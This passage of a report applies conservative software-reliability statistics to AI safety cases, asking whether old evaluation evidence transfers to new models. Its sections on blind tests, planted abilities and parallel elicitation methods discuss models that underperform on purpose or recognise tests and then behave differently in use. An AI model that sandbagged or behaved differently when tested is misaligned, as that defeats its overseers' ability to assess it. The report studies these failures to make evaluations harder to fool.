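### More capable is not the same as no worse

Engineers can often give good reasons for a high $c$, such as that the new version is the old one with some bugs fixed or an extra safety check added. For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since programmers are trying to reduce failures and usually succeed.

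This reasoning is reversed for an inability argument, because the failure is itself an ability, such as finding a usable flaw in someone's software. Developers are trying to make their models better at programming, and a new model that beats the old one on every coding test is *more* likely to fail in this sense, so $c$ should probably be well below 0.5.

For a harmful tendency, better alignment training could justify a higher $c$. But the assessor has little reason to raise $c$ if the only evidence of improvement is a behaviour test that the new model recognises more often than the old one did.

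Littlewood and colleagues also mention a famous case of misplaced confidence. Engineers reused part of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance system in Ariane 5, believing that it would operate under no harsher conditions in the new rocket. They were wrong, and the first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996.

### The old record is an optimistic starting point

Suppose an assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one ($c = 1$), takes everything known about the old system's reliability as the starting belief about the new one, and then updates it with fresh tests. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this method is optimistic, even though it gives the new system no credit for being better.

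In an invented example, an assessor thinks it equally likely that the old system never fails and that it fails one time in ten. The new system then passes 100 tests.

- **Shortcut:** The new system also either never fails or fails one time in ten. A system that fails one time in ten has a chance of only $0.9^{100}$, or 0.00003, of passing all the tests. The assessor all but rules it out, and the expected failure probability falls to about 0.000003.
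- **Cautious version:** If the old system was the bad kind, the new one might fail one time in a hundred. That is better than the old one, but such a system has a 37% chance of passing all the tests. The expected failure probability is about 0.0027, roughly a thousand times higher.

The tests easily expose a terrible system but can miss a mediocre one, and the shortcut leaves out the mediocre one.

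The effect is smaller in the paper's own example, where the old system's expected failure probability is about 0.001. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the shortcut gives 0.000083 and the cautious calculation gives 0.000138. After 100,000, the cautious figure is about three times the shortcut's.

No single starting belief is cautious for every purpose. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the most pessimistic belief depends on the claim the assessor wants to make and on the test results.

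### Adding fresh tests

The cautious method goes back to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then finds the worst result that any complete set of beliefs consistent with those beliefs could give.

Suppose the new system passes $n$ tests without a failure. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the expected failure probability is at most

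$$\frac{c\,p\,(1-p)^n + (1-c)\,z\,(1-z)^n}{c\,(1-p)^n + (1-c)(1-z)^n}$$

where $z$ is the failure probability of the worse system. The assessor picks the $z$ that makes the fraction largest. It is no longer 1, because a system that always fails would not have passed any tests.

For $p = 0.001$, $c = 0.9$ and 100 clean tests, the calculation goes like this:

1. A system that fails once in a thousand calls passes all 100 tests with probability $0.999^{100}$, or 0.905.
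2. The worst $z$ turns out to be about 0.0113, and such a system passes with probability 0.321.
3. The top of the fraction is $0.9 \times 0.001 \times 0.905 + 0.1 \times 0.0113 \times 0.321$, or 0.00118.
4. The bottom is $0.9 \times 0.905 + 0.1 \times 0.321$, or 0.846.
5. The limit is $0.00118 \div 0.846$, or about 0.0014.

So 100 fresh tests lower the limit far more than any improvement in the old record could. Further tests can't bring it below 0.001, because the assessor has given no reason to think either system is better than that.

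### If the test is blind

All this assumes that the test can detect a failure. The next calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper. Suppose there is an independent 10% chance that the test method can't detect failures on the new model, so every run passes whatever the model can do. This could happen if the model underperforms on purpose or the marking software can't recognise its successes.

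1. A model that fails once in a thousand calls now passes all 100 tests with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.905$, or 0.914.
2. The worst possible model is again one that always fails, since it passes whenever the test is blind, with probability 0.1.
3. The top of the fraction is $0.9 \times 0.001 \times 0.914 + 0.1 \times 1 \times 0.1$, or 0.0108.
4. The bottom is $0.9 \times 0.914 + 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 0.833.
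5. The limit is about 0.013, more than nine times as high as before.

More tests don't solve the problem:

| Clean tests | Limit if the method certainly works | Limit with a 10% chance of blindness |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.1009 | 0.1009 |
| 10 | 0.0047 | 0.0121 |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.0130 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0261 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.1009 |

The last column rises because a very long clean run is suspicious. A model that fails once in a thousand calls would almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 tests. If it doesn't, the likeliest explanation under these assumptions is that the test is blind, and the assessor is back where they started. (An assessor who thought the model might be much better than one failure in a thousand would become suspicious more slowly.)

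Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found the same pattern in a more general model. Once an assessor allows that test results may be correlated, confidence first rises with failure-free tests and then falls, because the tests might be too easy or the marking might miss failures. In some of their scenarios, an assessor who sees a few failures ends up more confident than one who sees none. In the illustration above, a single detected failure would prove that the test can detect failures.

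Independence is also a generous assumption, because the same gain in ability could make a model both more dangerous and better at recognising tests. If the test cannot detect problems in exactly the cases where the new model is worse, the limit after 100 clean tests is 0.110, slightly higher than with no tests.

### When more old evidence stops helping

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the approach to cases where the environment changes instead of the system. In one example, a company has driven autonomous cars in one city without a fatal accident and wants to use them in another, where it expects conditions to be no harder. The safety target is at most one fatality per 100 million miles. Salako and colleagues calculate how many miles the cars must drive without a fatality in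 the second city before an assessor can be 95% confident that they meet the target.

As clean miles accumulate in the first city, the number needed in the second falls at first, and can reach zero, but later rises without limit. It rises because what the assessor has said doesn't rule out that cars which are superb in the first city are slightly too dangerous in the second. That possibility carries more weight in the worst case as the first city's record improves.

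Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this belief, since experience rarely supports it. An absurd worst case can mean that the assessor left out something they know. The belief is less absurd for AI models, because a model that never does anything alarming in tests may have learned to recognise tests and could still behave badly in ordinary use.

### Confidence in the rest of the argument

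Transfer is only one source of doubt in a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) quantifies confidence in part of the cyber safety case template. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, a developer has to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since $0.993^7$ is about 0.95.

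If one of the seven is that the elicitation method still works on the new model, and the developer is 90% sure of it, overall confidence drops to about 86%. Perfect evidence for the other six would raise it only to 90%.

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers. They used language models to play a panel of experts estimating the probabilities, which makes the process easier to repeat but not necessarily more accurate. They also note that an argument with several independent routes to the same claim might need less confidence in each part.

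### Does evidence decay with time?

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, suggest that confidence in a decision fades exponentially unless someone renews the evidence:

$$\text{confidence at time } t \approx \text{initial confidence} \times e^{-\lambda (t-t_0)}$$

Here $t_0$ is when the evidence was fresh, and $\lambda$ sets how fast confidence decays. If confidence halves every six months, 96% falls to 48% after six months and 24% after a year. Srivastava and Sah conclude that organisations should schedule the next assessment according to the measured rate of decay instead of at fixed intervals.

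They offer the formula only as an illustration, and caution that real decay often isn't steady and can happen in sudden jumps. We would expect exponential decay on average if evidence had the same chance of becoming worthless each month. But evidence about an AI model mostly becomes doubtful when the developer changes the model, and developers know when they are doing that. If a model stays the same for a year, evidence about it may lose some value as people find better ways to prompt it, while the release of a new model could make the same evidence useless immediately.

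Counting releases would be more realistic. If each new model brings a 10% chance that a method stops working, the chance that it has kept working throughout three releases could be as low as 70%. With $c = 0.7$ and $p = 0.001$, the limit before any fresh tests is about 0.30.

### A margin, a discount or no credit

A developer could use any of three rules for old evidence.

A **safety margin** requires the new model to score well below the danger threshold. It needs no probabilities, anyone can check it, and it works well when errors are modest and of a known size. But it is hard to decide how large the margin should be. The elicitation gaps described in earlier sections include 12 points for Mathstral with worked examples, 49 for the largest PaLM on questions containing "not", and 68 for InstructGPT with flipped labels. A margin of 15 points covers only the smallest gap. A margin of 70 covers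 all three, but with a danger threshold of 80, only models that score below 10 would pass. No margin helps if the test is blind, meaning that a dangerous model could score zero on it.

A **numerical discount** counts old evidence for less than fresh evidence. The best argument for using one is that people have to make decisions before they have perfect evidence, and without a number they still have to judge how much the old evidence is worth. A discount also lets an assessor combine old and new results and see which doubt matters most. There is a precedent in medicine, where the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of draft guidance, covers "borrowing" data from earlier trials.

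The form of the discount matters more than its size. Suppose an assessor has 1,000 clean tests of the old model and starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely. After $n$ clean tests, the expected failure probability is $1/(n+2)$.

- If each old test counts for a fifth of a fresh one, the 1,000 tests are worth 200, and the expected failure probability is $1/202$, or 0.005.
- If there is a 90% chance that the old tests apply fully and a 10% chance that they don't apply at all, it is $0.9 \times 1/1002 + 0.1 \times 1/2$, or 0.051.

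The first discount gives a figure ten times lower than the second, even though it sounds much harsher because it throws away 80% of the evidence. It treats old evidence as weaker fresh evidence, but a test method that has reversed provides no evidence of safety.

Some engineers distrust such numbers altogether. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development metrics, because the available methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed".

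The strictest rule gives old evidence no credit until revalidation. Salako and colleagues describe an industrial safety standard, IEC 61508, that accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict because small changes rarely ruin reliability. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* adds the condition that failure detection must have been perfect throughout.

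There is a good philosophical argument for the strict rule. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recalls a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", which means green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

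Similarly, if a prompt has improved every model up to a certain size, the results fit both the claim that it helps at any size and the claim that it helps only up to that size. More tests on the same models can't show which is true. An assessor needs either a reason why the prompt works, which would indicate when it should stop working, or a test on the new model. Reynolds also argues that two well-supported steps don't always produce a well-supported conclusion. An assessor could have good evidence that a method worked on the old model and a carefully measured score on the new one, and still not know whether the method works on the new one.

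For a finished model whose release depends on an inability argument, giving old evidence no credit until it is revalidated seems the best of the three options. The developer already has the model, and a comparison with plain questions costs little relative to training. A margin can then cover the remaining gap. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) would support this approach by asking a test's creators to state when its reuse on new models is still valid and what should make people reconsider that reuse.

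Before a training run there is no new model to test, so the strict rule would leave the developer with no evidence. Discounting the old evidence is more useful at that stage, provided that the discount allows for the chance that the evidence is worthless.

### Finding an ability and failing to find one

The three rules matter most for evidence that a model *can't* do something. If a model finds a serious flaw in real software, that shows it can, whatever its elicitation gap. But if it fails to find one, a better method discovered later could easily reverse the result. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 95% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games within months, without any change to the model.

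A demonstrated ability is also stronger evidence about the next model. Abilities mostly grow from one generation to the next, so a developer whose last model could do something dangerous should assume that the new one can too. If that assumption is wrong, the error is usually safe, because the developer would add unnecessary safeguards.

A demonstration of an ability counts only if the model used the ability being tested, rather than, for example, finding the answers in a file. Evidence of a tendency is also a weaker guide to later models than evidence of an ability, because developers can train an unwanted tendency out of the next model.

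Srivastava and Sah draw a related distinction between showing that a system has no serious failures and showing that it brings some benefit. They expect the standard of proof to be higher for safety, since deploying an unsafe system is usually a worse mistake than keeping a useless one.

### How often do methods really reverse?

Salako and colleagues recommend using the history of similar systems to decide how confident to be that a new system is no worse than the old one. For AI test methods, the obvious history is the published cases of reversal. These overstate how often reversals happen, because the Inverse Scaling Prize and the work on longer thinking were both designed to find tasks that would show a decline, and researchers rarely publish a paper just to report that a prompt still works on a new model.

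This bias could be large. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairings of an old method with a new model are reversals. If researchers publish half of the reversals and 5% of the other results, the literature will contain 25 reversals and about 48 other results. A reader would see a reversal rate of about a third, when the true rate is 5%.

Silent failures, by contrast, are underreported. A test that misses a problem produces clean results, which look like good news, so nobody investigates. Companies can also keep quiet about methods that stopped working in their own tests. The record therefore probably overstates visible reversals and understates silent failures, but nobody can yet say by how much.

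It would help to compare every method with plain questions on every new model and publish all the results. But it would take a long time to justify a high $c$. Even if a method worked on 20 new models in a row, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Getting that limit below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. Models change too much between the first and the last for the early successes to count fully, so checking the new model directly is a better use of effort.

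### Checks on the new model

Some of these checks take little work. The easiest is to test for abilities that the model is already known to have. If a developer's own engineers rely on the new model to find bugs every day, but it fails to find bugs under the test protocol, the protocol is at fault. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends a similar check for robots that revise their own learning, in which engineers keep a standard set of cases from one generation to the next and rerun them after each change.

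Developers often train smaller versions of a new model, and can test each one both with the elicitation method and with plain questions. If the method's benefit shrinks as size increases, the method may start to lower scores in slightly larger models. Testing several sizes separates the effect of size from other changes better than a comparison with last year's model. But the PaLM results show that predictions from three smaller models can be badly wrong about the fourth, so the largest model needs to be tested both ways too.

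**Planted abilities.** A developer can train a copy of the new model to hide an ability, as in the experiments with password-locked models, and then see whether the method recovers it. In the blind-test illustration, a single recovery would rule out total blindness and lower the limit from 0.013 back to 0.0014. Checking whether the method misses only some abilities takes more trials. If it recovers all 29 of 29 planted abilities, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of abilities of that kind. Natural abilities may be harder or easier to recover than planted ones, and the extra training makes the copy a slightly different model.

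The people tuning the method shouldn't know which abilities their colleagues have planted for the final check. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes the general point that evidence which has influenced a system's development can't also serve as an untouched final evaluation.

**Methods in parallel.** A tester can run two or more elicitation methods and a plain question on the same tasks, and use the highest score. This would have caught the reversal in the invented example at the start of the report. It also protects against blindness, but only if the methods have different weaknesses. Suppose the model passes 100 tests with each of two methods, and each method has a 10% chance of being blind. If those chances are independent, the limit falls from 0.013 to 0.0023. If both methods are blind for the same reason, for instance because the model recognises both as tests, the limit is still about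 0.014.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studied this kind of dependence in a safety argument that combined testing with a formal check of the software against its specification. In one plausible example, adding the formal check cut the remaining doubt to a third. But a wrong specification could undermine both parts, since testers may rely on it to decide what counts as a failure. In some cases, adding a second, entirely favourable argument left the assessor *less* confident than the first alone.

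Two AI test methods that use the same judge model can share a weakness. A developer with a limited budget would therefore gain more from adding a second method with a different judge, or from testing the first method on a few planted abilities, than from running the first method another thousand times.
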